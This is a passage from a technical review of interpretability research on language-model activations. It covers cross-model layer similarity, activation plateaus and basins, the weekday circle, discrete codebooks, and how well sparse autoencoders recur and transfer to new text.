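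The result also depends on the input. On random strings of characters, the match between corresponding depths disappeared. Early and late layers mostly grouped strings with the same last few characters, while middle layers grouped them differently in different models. A weak match remained when one model received English books and the other received German translations, with the highest similarity in the middle layers. So some of what the models share is probably meaning, not just wording.

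These comparisons distinguish a change of frame from a change of content. A rotation $Q$ leaves every cosine as it was:

$$\cos(Qx,Qy)=\cos(x,y).$$

The ice-climbing text has different neighbours at layer 10 and layer 30, so layer 30's activations aren't just a rotation of layer 10's. Stretching some directions or shifting the mean could be enough to change the neighbours, and Wolfram and Schein don't describe subtracting the mean. But it would be surprising if independently trained models stretched and shifted their activations in the same way at the same relative depths unless these changes reflected something the models compute.

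An activation can keep its earlier information even when its neighbours change completely. In the example with perpendicular updates, the starting vector is still fully present after 12 layers, but it contributes only 7% of the energy, so later additions largely determine which activations are close. Different models seem to make similar additions in a similar order. The evidence covers only the last token of each text, so it doesn't show whether tokens in the middle of a sentence follow the same sequence.

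### Paths through depth

Other work treats a token's activations at successive layers as points on a path. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that paths from independent texts cluster along a curved, low-dimensional region, and that a random process with few parameters approximates them well. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts followed the last token of each of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its activation before each attention and feed-forward component, which gives 64 points per path.

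For most of the 4,096 dimensions, values at successive points correlated above 0.8 across texts, and the correlations rose with depth. Computing a correlation subtracts each dimension's mean, so a vector common to all texts can't produce these correlations, but adding each step's update to the existing value can. Correlations between successive points are also weak evidence of similarity between distant layers. If each step changed a value independently and left a correlation of 0.95 with the previous point, the correlation over all 63 steps would be 0.04.

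Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the activations to two PCA dimensions and found that the paths of different texts followed a similar curve. Much of this curve may just be the average activation changing from layer to layer. They subtracted a single mean for all layers together, so the differences between the layers' averages remain, and every text shares those differences. Subtracting each layer's own mean would show how similar the paths are without them.

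They also plotted the value of each dimension against its rate of change. The points circled an average of 10.7 times over the 64 steps, compared with about zero after shuffling the layers. Any smooth signal that goes up and down makes such loops, so they don't show that a state keeps returning. The signal's value rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while it is negative, so the point can only circle in one direction. Random signals with the same smoothness would be a better control than shuffled layers. A loop in one dimension also doesn't mean that the whole activation has returned to an earlier state.

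An intervention offers better evidence of a preferred path. For one prompt, Fernando and Guitchounts replaced activations with points from a grid in the two-dimensional PCA space and let the model continue. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths tended to move back towards the original one. After changes at layers 0 and 31 they often didn't, although the abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. The recovery was only partial, and they measured it in two of the 4,096 dimensions. If they left the earlier tokens unchanged, attention could have restored information from those tokens.

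Activations from the middle of a model can also be useful near its beginning. In a 2026 experiment, injecting a weighted sum of middle-layer activations at an early layer replaced a prompt and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The layers must therefore have enough in common for the later computation to use this vector. But the residual stream carries the vector forward, so it reaches the middle layers even if the early layers don't use it, and the early layers may never produce such a state themselves. Rotating the vector at random before injecting it would show whether its direction matters, and checking what the next few layers add in response would show whether they can already use it.

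### States, features or a sequence of changes

The evidence best fits a similar sequence of changes, in which each layer adds different features from a common stock. This sequence is gradual, and none of the studies shows that it consists of separate steps. The data do not favour the same states recurring at every layer, because neighbours would then stay the same with depth and a dictionary from one layer would work on another. The idea that the same features persist in a changing frame fits better, but only partly. Layers do share features, but aligning them with the tuned lens did not increase the sharing over many tokens, and a rotation alone can't explain why neighbours change.

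Sharing one dictionary of features across layers reduces description length only slightly. At 8 bits per number, replacing the five Pythia-70M dictionaries with one saves about 540 million bits, or roughly half a bit per token over a billion tokens. Specifying which 32 features are active still takes about 360 bits per token at every layer. A code could save much more by predicting which features the next layer will add, if the changes from layer to layer are regular enough.

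## Whether the model treats nearby activations as one state

One label can stand in for a region of activations only if the model hardly responds to differences within that region. Researchers can test this without fitting a codebook by moving a single activation slightly and measuring how much the later layers change. If the region works as a discrete state, small moves should have almost no effect until the activation crosses the region's edge, where the output should change abruptly. If the model uses a continuous code, the output should change gradually throughout the move. Steering experiments, such as those in which Shafran and colleagues move activations towards centroids, test whether the endpoint is meaningful but don't measure how the output changes during the move.

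### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, applied this test to pairs of prompts. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for each prompt, which gives two vectors $a$ and $b$. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, replaced $a$ with a point on the straight line from $a$ to $b$, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved:

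$$d(\alpha)=\|F(a)-F(a+\alpha(b-a))\| .$$

Here $F$ stands for the rest of the model, and $\alpha$ takes 50 values from 0 to 1. If the model responded in proportion to $\alpha$, a plot of $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ against $\alpha$ would be a straight line. If $a$ and $b$ lay in separate states, the plot would be flat at both ends with a jump in between.

Both shapes occurred in Qwen2-0.5B. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in", the curve was flat, jumped, and was flat again. For another two, in which someone opened a dusty book and released a cloud of either "mist" or "dust", the curve was almost straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and that the second two probably share one.

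The conclusion about the second pair is less certain, because dividing by $d(1)$ hides the total change in the output. Two activations in one region should give nearly the same output, so $d(1)$ should be small. A continuous code would instead produce a straight line with a large $d(1)$. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less, possibly because better models make finer distinctions.

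They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. In OLMo, the curves were close to straight before training and became steeper as training went on. The steepening levelled off sooner in the 1B model than in the 7B model.

Some steepness in the middle comes from the geometry of the test. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, the direction of the interpolated vector turns at a rate of

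$$\frac{d\theta}{d\alpha}=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2},$$

which is twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends. Models that normalize activations respond mainly to direction, so this alone bends the curve slightly. But untrained models normalize as well, and their curves stay nearly straight, so the jumps must come mostly from training.

We can't infer the number of regions from this result, because two unrelated passages would usually fall in different regions whether the model had a hundred or a hundred million.

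### How the layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the part of the model that produces the flat stretches, which they call plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, each layer flattened the curve a little more and sharpened the jump. They then held either the feed-forward or the attention outputs fixed at their average over the whole interpolation. Fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs had little effect. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without layer normalization. Some pairs of prompts produced no plateaus even in the unmodified model.

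A small effect per layer is enough to produce a sharp jump at the output. Let $p$ be the activation's position between $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 1, and suppose every layer multiplies the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by 1.1. A point 40% of the way to $b$ would be at 39% after one layer, 26% after ten and 0.003% after 34. No single layer in this example splits the range between $a$ and $b$ into two states, but the 34 layers together do. A jump at the output therefore means that later layers remove some of the differences between early activations, but it doesn't mean that early activations come in discrete kinds.

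Shafran and colleagues found that K-means error in the late layers of Gemma and Llama kept falling steadily as they added centroids, which suggests that activations there are not easy to cluster. This is compatible with the layers rounding activations off in this way, because interpolation changes one token's activation along one line, while natural activations also differ in everything that attention has added from the context.

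### Which activations have plateaus

In the earliest of these tests, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Interim research report*) rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a plateau that random vectors from a normal distribution did not have.

A rotation of 40 degrees moves a vector by $2\sin 20^\circ\approx 0.68$ of its length, so the squared error is about 47% of its squared length. If a change that large has little effect on GPT-2's output, a coarse code could have a large error and still work well. This may not hold for a K-means codebook, because its errors don't point in random directions. Each error is the difference between one real activation and an average of others, and in the same experiments GPT-2 was sensitive to smaller moves towards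 another real activation than in random directions. Heimersheim has since become less confident in this difference in sensitivity, because a baseline effect may explain much of it.

Heimersheim and Mendel also predicted that activations assembled from SAE features would have plateaus, as they should if the model uses those features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that such activations don't have plateaus like those of real activations. Either the SAE's features differ from the model's, or real activations have a further regularity that a sum of features lacks.

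In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared natural activations with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance, a stricter control of the kind that the K-means scores for Pythia-70M lacked. They drew a circle around the origin through two vectors, passed every point on it through a few middle layers, and measured how fast the output changed along the circle. The speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier, between natural activations from random documents but not between the random vectors, so the model's response depends on more than the variance in each direction.

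On 128 fresh pairs of natural activations, the height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938–0.996, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, with ties counting half. It gives a rough lower limit on the number of states. Two natural activations in the same basin have a barrier of zero, so they can at best tie with a synthetic pair. If a share $s$ of the natural pairs lie in one basin, then

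$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

The reported values imply that $s$ is at most about 12% in one model and 1% in another. If all basins are equally common, the first model has at least 8 basins and the second at least 125. The values give no upper limit, because if almost any two activations have a barrier between them, the model could have a basin for every word or even for every activation, which would not be a short list. Finlayson and colleagues expect that activations of one token in slightly different contexts may lie in a continuous low-dimensional region.

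The basins also depend on which directions one examines. Along the directions that separate the average English, Chinese and Greek activations in Llama, Finlayson and colleagues found three basins, one for each language. Some activations within the English basin have barriers between them along other directions. The language basins were of some use for steering English text towards Chinese. Moving each activation to the lowest point of the next basin left 6.6% of predictions on new web text non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% when moving every activation by the best fixed distance.

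### Plateaus without a list of states

Activations made of many features could also have plateaus. If small changes in each feature's strength did not affect the model's output, every combination of active features would have its own plateau. There are very many such combinations, so plateaus alone would not mean that there are few states.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the edges of plateaus depend on features. They used directions such as the difference between average activations for prompts about "he" and "she", and compared moves along one direction with moves along a mixture of two. If two directions each break the plateau after a move of size $r$, their model implies that an equal mixture breaks it at

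$$r_{\text{mix}}=2^{\frac12-\frac1p}\,r .$$

With $p=2$, only the total size of the move matters. As $p$ grows, each direction acts more as if it had its own threshold, and the mixture has to move as much as 41% further.

In Gemma-2-9B, the mean value of $p$ was 2.42 for these concept directions and 2.28 for common SAE features, but only 2.03–2.05 for random directions, PCA directions and differences between unrelated activations. A mixture of two concept directions therefore had to move the activation about 6% further than a single direction did, compared with under 1% for the controls. The difference is small but consistent, and $p$ for concept directions also exceeded 2 in five other models. Janiak and colleagues named Gemma as the one exception to their results, but given these values, that exception may not apply to every Gemma model or every way of moving the activation.

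These results fit sparse features better than whole-activation states, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that activations might instead lie on a continuous manifold, with the layers pushing stray vectors back onto it. A random move would barely test how the model responds to changes along such a manifold. If the manifold has 20 dimensions and the activation has 4,096, only about 0.5% of the move's squared length lies along the manifold. The other 99.5% could have no effect on the output even if the model responds smoothly to every change that occurs in real text. Distinguishing states from a manifold therefore requires moving activations along the proposed manifold.

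### Seven weekdays on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a manifold in a language model, because their activations lie in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the whole circle or only seven places on it. They averaged the activations of each day's name over many sentences and drew a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through the seven averages. Between the averages, the curve's path comes from the interpolation formula, not from data.

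The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Gupta and colleagues changed the weekday's activation at layer 2 to

$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c_s,$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the curve. They moved $u$ around the circle in equal steps and recorded the effect at the full stop, in the model's predictions and in the layer 28 activation. Both changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. The contrast grew from layer to layer, as it did in GPT-2 Large. When they steered near the output instead, at layer 28, the predictions changed more smoothly.

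They also measured sensitivity to tiny moves in any direction, using the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer 28 activation with respect to the layer 2 activation. On a grid covering the circle, its interior and some of the space outside, sensitivity was low in seven areas that stretched outwards from the centre like spokes, one through each weekday.

How strong the pattern is depends on the direction and the model. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between weekdays than at them:

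| Direction of the small move | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the weekday space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The weekdays in Llama therefore only approximate flat regions with sharp edges. If sensitivity along the circle were 3.71 times higher throughout the half of each arc farthest from a weekday, that half would account for 79% of the change and the half near the weekdays for 21%. If sensitivity were uniform, each half would account for 50%. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL gives 57% and 43%, a small difference.

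The steps could come from the model's output vocabulary, which has tokens for Monday and Tuesday but none for anything in between. To check this, Gupta and colleagues set the probability of the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) to zero and measured the predictions again. The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens also followed the pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors resembled those of weekday names no more than random tokens' did. The weekday tokens therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

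### What could lie between two days

If the weekday circle is a continuous code, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as the time of day. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama on sentences stating a clock time and a weekday, and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

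The model then predicted an hour after phrases such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part along the weekday circle, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model thus has a usable representation of the time of day, but that representation does not lie on the weekday circle.

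Another candidate is uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For an even split between days two apart, the activations were only about 0.2 days in angle from the nearest spoke, whereas averaging the two days would have put them a full day from each. As the split became more even, the activations moved towards the centre along one of the two spokes, from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. Once the sentence made the other day more likely, most of them lay on that day's spoke. Five other ways of phrasing the uncertainty gave the same pattern, although the spokes of adjacent days were too close together to separate cleanly.

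The uncertainty test rules out a smooth passage from one day to the other, but one of seven labels still wouldn't fully describe the activation, because confidence varies continuously along each spoke. A code would need to record both the day and a strength, just as an SAE records which feature is active and how strongly.

In ordinary text, activations also occupy the space between the days. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and the rest, from other documents, to test which parts of it the activations occupy. At layer 28, activations of the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Seven centroids fitted to these activations would often give the wrong day.

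Most of this scatter came from the context. For each excerpt, the researchers replaced the final word with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clear clusters appeared. Judging by the squared distances, about seven eighths of the original scatter was a shift that all seven days shared, so context moves the whole circle without rotating it much.

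This result supports treating each activation as the sum of a context part and a day part, rather than as a point in one of seven fixed regions of activation space. It is weaker evidence against a continuous circle than the clean clusters suggest, because the experiment used only seven words. If activations were exactly such a sum, subtracting the average would leave seven points for any seven words. The test could have revealed contexts that rotate the circle, and it found few, but it could not test a day between Monday and Tuesday.

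### The case for continuous codes

Gupta and colleagues discuss two earlier findings that favour a continuous circle. In one, by their account, Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the weekday curve at layer 28, and the probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts, arithmetic questions about weekdays, and found steps when they changed the named day at layer 2 but a smooth response when they changed the answer position at layer 28. The two results don't conflict, because few layers remain after layer 28 to sharpen a smooth change into steps, whereas a change at layer 2 passes through 26 more. Neither layer is clearly the right one for deciding what the activation itself represents. A one-label code would probably do less harm in early layers, because later layers can still correct its errors.

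The other finding comes from Engels and colleagues, who reported that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but objected that it is small, that unrelated phrases have a similar effect, and that the model doesn't seem to use the shift to predict the time.

Even if the model treats the seven weekdays as separate states, it may treat other concepts differently. The training text has no word for a point halfway between two weekdays, so the model had little reason to learn a smooth response between them. Colours and positions along a line of text do take intermediate values in the data, but Gupta and colleagues leave such concepts to future work. Shai and colleagues' small transformers, which reproduced a fractal of belief states, had to distinguish many intermediate values to predict well.

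### Networks retrained to use codes

Tamkin and colleagues forced networks to use discrete codes instead of looking for them. Each of their codebooks compares the incoming vector $a$ with every code by cosine similarity and passes on the sum of the $k$ most similar ones:

$$a\;\mapsto\;\sum_{i\in S(a)}c_i .$$

The codes have no adjustable strengths. With 10,000 codes in a codebook, naming one takes 14 bits, naming eight takes 91 and naming 100 takes 804. The codebooks were added to an already trained model, and the whole network was then trained further, partly to predict the next token and partly to keep the codes close to the vectors they replace.

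The table shows the resulting prediction losses for a one-layer model of children's stories and a 24-layer model of Wikipedia text with 410 million parameters:

| Codebooks | Stories, 1 layer | Wikipedia, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None, with further training on the same text | 1.57 | 2.41 |
| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 1.66 | 2.74 |
| Attention heads, 64 codes each | not given | 2.55 |
| Feed-forward blocks, 100 codes each | 1.57 | 3.03 |
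| Feed-forward blocks, 16 codebooks with 64 codes each | not given | 2.57 |

The paper describes the drop in performance as modest. With eight codes per attention head, the larger model's loss rises by 0.33, which raises its perplexity by 39%. The resulting loss is close to the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

This version of the model is also far from having one label per layer. It has 16 attention heads in each of 24 layers, so the codes take about 35,000 bits per token, compared with 288 for a 12-bit label at every layer. Its feed-forward blocks are unrestricted. Because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs, it can take an enormous number of values even when every addition comes from a list.

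The codes come closer to real states on the digit strings from a 100-state machine. Codes that marked a state had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. The researchers then replaced the codes in the feed-forward blocks with those for a different state. Over 500 random replacements, the predictions shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Replacing codes in only one block, or only in the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. So the codes function as states in this network, although the information is spread over several blocks. In later layers, two states sometimes shared a code, usually when they led to similar next tokens.

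The interventions show how the retrained network works, but the original network may have worked differently. Suppose a layer in the original network passes on a continuous number between 0 and 1. Ten codes, each chosen from a pair, can represent 1,024 values, and further training can teach the next layer to read them. The retrained network would then perform almost as well using discrete codes, even though the original had no discrete states. Success after retraining shows that the codes can carry enough information for the task.

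Leaving the original network unchanged better tests what it already used. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks at the attention heads, next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 31.2%, compared with 46.2% when the rest of the network could also adapt. On children's stories it was 47.1% instead of 57.9%, and on the digit strings the share of valid moves was 58.5% instead of 96.4%. In both language models, even a network trained from scratch with its codebooks did better than the unchanged one. Most of the success therefore depended on the network adapting to the codes.

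The poor results don't rule out states in the original networks. The codebooks discard each vector's strength, and they act at every layer at once, so small errors can build up. A different code might fit the original networks better.

### Codes without consistent meanings

A network can also depend on discrete codes that mean little to people. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studies IRIS, an agent that turns each image of a game into several codes from a list of 512 and uses a transformer that learns to predict what happens next from those codes. The researchers let a trained agent play 714 episodes of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and computed heatmaps of the image areas most closely tied to each code.

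They cut out these areas and compared them using a separate image-recognition network. For most codes, the cut-outs were hardly more alike than random ones, though a few codes consistently marked things such as grass, water or stone. The evidence is limited because 90% of the heatmaps were blank and the recognition network was trained on ImageNet pictures, not on this game. But a plausible explanation for the result is that IRIS learns to rebuild the whole image from all its codes together, so nothing requires any one code to stand for one object.

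Combinations of codes might be more meaningful. The two pairs that occurred together most often did mark consistent parts of the image, but each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of the images, and one appeared only in a single episode, where successive images are nearly the same.

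## What survives new text, new training runs and random controls

A code can reconstruct activations well even if its parts don't correspond to anything in the model. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle, and two runs of K-means each divide it into ten equal arcs, with the boundaries from one run falling in the middle of the arcs from the other. Both codes explain about 97% of the variance, on new points as well as old ones, but they share no centroids. Two points with the same label in one run have only a 50% chance of sharing a label in the other. A code can also be the same in every run but reconstruct activations poorly. For example, K-means with a single centroid always returns the average activation, which explains none of the variance.

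Reconstruction and recurrence need separate tests. New text mainly tests whether a code still reconstructs activations. Retraining with a new seed tests whether the same parts of the code appear again. Random controls show what score to expect from a code that has learned little or nothing.

### New kinds of text

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how much a general SAE loses on specialized text. They trained one on educational web pages, using activations from layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, and also took a published SAE for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested both on UN debates, chemistry texts and Russian web pages. Then they trained a small additional SAE on the errors that the general one made in each domain. It had 1,024 features, about five of them active per token, and its output was added to the general reconstruction.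 The table gives the percentage of variance explained:

| Text | Qwen, general SAE | Qwen, with extra features | Llama, general SAE | Llama, with extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9 | 71.7–71.9 | 67.2 | 67.1–67.6 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |

The general SAEs lost almost nothing on UN debates but 12–15 points on chemistry. On Russian, the Qwen SAE lost 26 points and the Llama SAE less than two, perhaps because their training texts contained different amounts of Russian.

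The paper also lists prediction losses, which it describes as the change caused by splicing in the reconstructions. For Qwen on general text, the figure is 2.385. An increase that large would multiply perplexity by 11, so the figures are more likely total losses. Under either reading, the difference between the two versions of an SAE shows how much the extra features changed the loss. On Russian text, they lowered Qwen's loss by 2.66. Unless Qwen predicts better with the improved reconstructions than with its original activations, splicing in the general SAE's reconstructions must have raised the loss by at least 2.66, enough to multiply perplexity by 14. In the other five cases, the extra features lowered the loss by 0.11–0.21.

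The missing part takes about 78 bits to describe, 43 to name five features out of 1,024 and 35 for their strengths. On the Russian text, adding these features halves Qwen's unexplained variance, which would save up to about 1,770 bits if the residual were Gaussian and evenly spread. Some of the gain could come from a single constant vector. If Russian text shifts all activations by the same amount, an SAE that misses the shift makes the same error on every token. Koriagin and colleagues compared several ways of adding or retraining features, but they did not test an SAE with only its constant refitted.

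Specializing the whole dictionary makes it fit general text less well. After full retraining on UN debates, the Qwen SAE explained 85.0% of the variance there but only 51.5% on general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also found that SAEs each trained for one domain explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a public collection of general SAEs for Gemma 2. Training differences other than the choice of text may account for part of that gap.

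Changing the model can matter less than changing the text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, in the chat version. Replacing activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by 0.886 in the chat version and 0.863 in the base version. Either increase more than doubles perplexity. Both were measured on web text, so they don't show how well the SAEs would work on conversations.

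### Why new text hurts

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, propose that new text rotates the subspace that activations mostly use. For each kind of text, they compute the matrix $M=\mathbb E[hh^\top]$, where $h$ is an activation, and take its $r$ leading eigenvectors. If $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto the two resulting subspaces, the mismatch is

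$$\Delta=\|\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{old}}\|_F .$$

Projecting the new activations onto the old subspace loses more of them than projecting onto the new one. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra loss lies between

$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$ on the new text, in descending order. For example, suppose activations in a plane have nine units of energy along one line and one unit across it. Keeping only that line loses 10% of the energy. Keeping a line 30 degrees away loses 30%.

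An SAE is less restricted than a projection. It usually has more features than dimensions, so its dictionary can span the whole space, but representing a new direction with only a few active features is difficult. The matrix $M$ also includes the mean and any massive activations, which could almost entirely determine its leading eigenvectors.

The proposed repair rotates the dictionary onto the new subspace and refits its directions, but leaves the encoder unchanged. Each activation therefore keeps the same active features with the same strengths, but the directions of those features change. Lim and colleagues report that this matches or beats full retraining on the new text in tests of how features affect the model's output. If so, the features' labels transfer to new text better than their directions do. They caution that a feature's meaning may change even if its activity stays the same.

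A direction that recurs in many documents need not mean the same thing in each. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Two of these features, with nearly opposite directions, seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along several such pairs and had a language model judge which feature's examples each continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same text, 2–5% of the judgements were unclear, compared with 53–80% when they came from other texts. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a continuation shares its topic with the text it continues.

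Training text also affects how well features separate the senses of a word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), an SAE for GPT-2 had higher recall when trained on general text and higher precision when trained on sentences from the test's dataset.

### New training runs

Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) found that two SAEs for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features, though they were trained on identical data and differed only in their random starting points. Delisle and Tan's own, smaller dictionaries share 44–68%. These rates are far above chance, because a match requires a cosine of 0.7 and two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

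Features that fail to recur individually can still together span the same subspace. Suppose one run finds ten perpendicular features that span ten dimensions, and another finds a random rotation of them within the same space. The best match for a feature typically has a cosine of about 0.5, so hardly any count as shared, although both sets can represent exactly the same vectors. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) report a similar pattern, in which individual features often fail to recur but the subspaces they span largely do. The features that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

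Subspace agreement is only informative for small groups of features. Two whole dictionaries of 3,072 features can each span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, so they would agree perfectly even if both were random. Two random 300-dimensional subspaces share about 39% of their energy. If small groups agree well above the random baseline, the most natural explanation is that activations vary continuously within each group's subspace, and the axes found depend on the training run.

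### The most important features

In models with strong massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that the features most important to the model recur less reliably than others across training runs. They measured each feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's loss rose. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

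The cause is the way an SAE rebuilds PC1. To produce a signal of size $s$ along the unit vector $v_1$, it can use one feature that points along $v_1$. It can also use two features

$$d_\pm=\sqrt a\,v_1\pm\sqrt{1-a}\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v_1$, because

$$s\,v_1=\frac{s}{2\sqrt a}\,(d_++d_-).$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for every choice of $u$. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize their strengths, so its training objective doesn't favor any one choice. Different runs learn different sets of partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each dictionary contained 38–106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of tiles recurred. Some dictionaries also had one or two features that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and those recurred in every run.

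Cancellation also explains why tiles look so important. With $a=0.1$, deleting $d_+$ leaves

$$\tfrac12 s\,v_1-1.5\,s\,u .$$

Half of the PC1 signal is missing, but a new component along $u$ accounts for 90% of the squared error. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top 50 features that lie outside PC1. This raised the loss by 88–100% as much as removing the whole features did.

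A penalty on strengths gives training a reason to choose. With $a=0.1$, the two tiles need a total strength of about $3.2s$, while one aligned feature needs only $s$. The table shows how many of the top 50 features recur, in percent, for a TopK SAE, a JumpReLU SAE (which learns an activation threshold for each feature) and an older type that penalizes the sum of the strengths:

| Model | TopK | JumpReLU | Penalty on strengths |
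|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 32 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 12 | 98.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 61 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 75 | 95 |

Adding a small penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2 raised the figure from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and content FVU by less than 1%. The penalty also increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to 1,307, but 72% of them recurred, up from 3%. Initializing one feature along PC1 reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised sharing in the top 50 to 68%, but worsened reconstruction.

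Sending PC1 separately, which also improved reconstruction in Qwen, raised top-50 sharing in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking worked about as well. But the most important remaining features each matter much less. In GPT-2, removing one raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for one of the original top 50.

The measure of importance also affects the results. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another of its typical nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features already recurred without the bypass, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did. The surprising GPT-2 result therefore depends partly on setting strengths to zero, while the Pythia-1.4B result is more robust.

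Removing PC1 hardly makes the rest of the dictionary more stable across training runs. Overall, 44–68% of features are still shared between runs, so a third to a half depend on the run. Massive activations explain why the top-ranked features were unstable, but not why so many ordinary features are.

Some features that look like artefacts of SAE training come from the model. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the very frequently active features at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer very frequently active features than an SAE trained after the removal of an equal number of rarer features. If SAE training produced such features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned them again.

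### Dictionaries with random directions

Even features that recur may not be better than random ones on the usual tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly.
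- In the nearly frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random start.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

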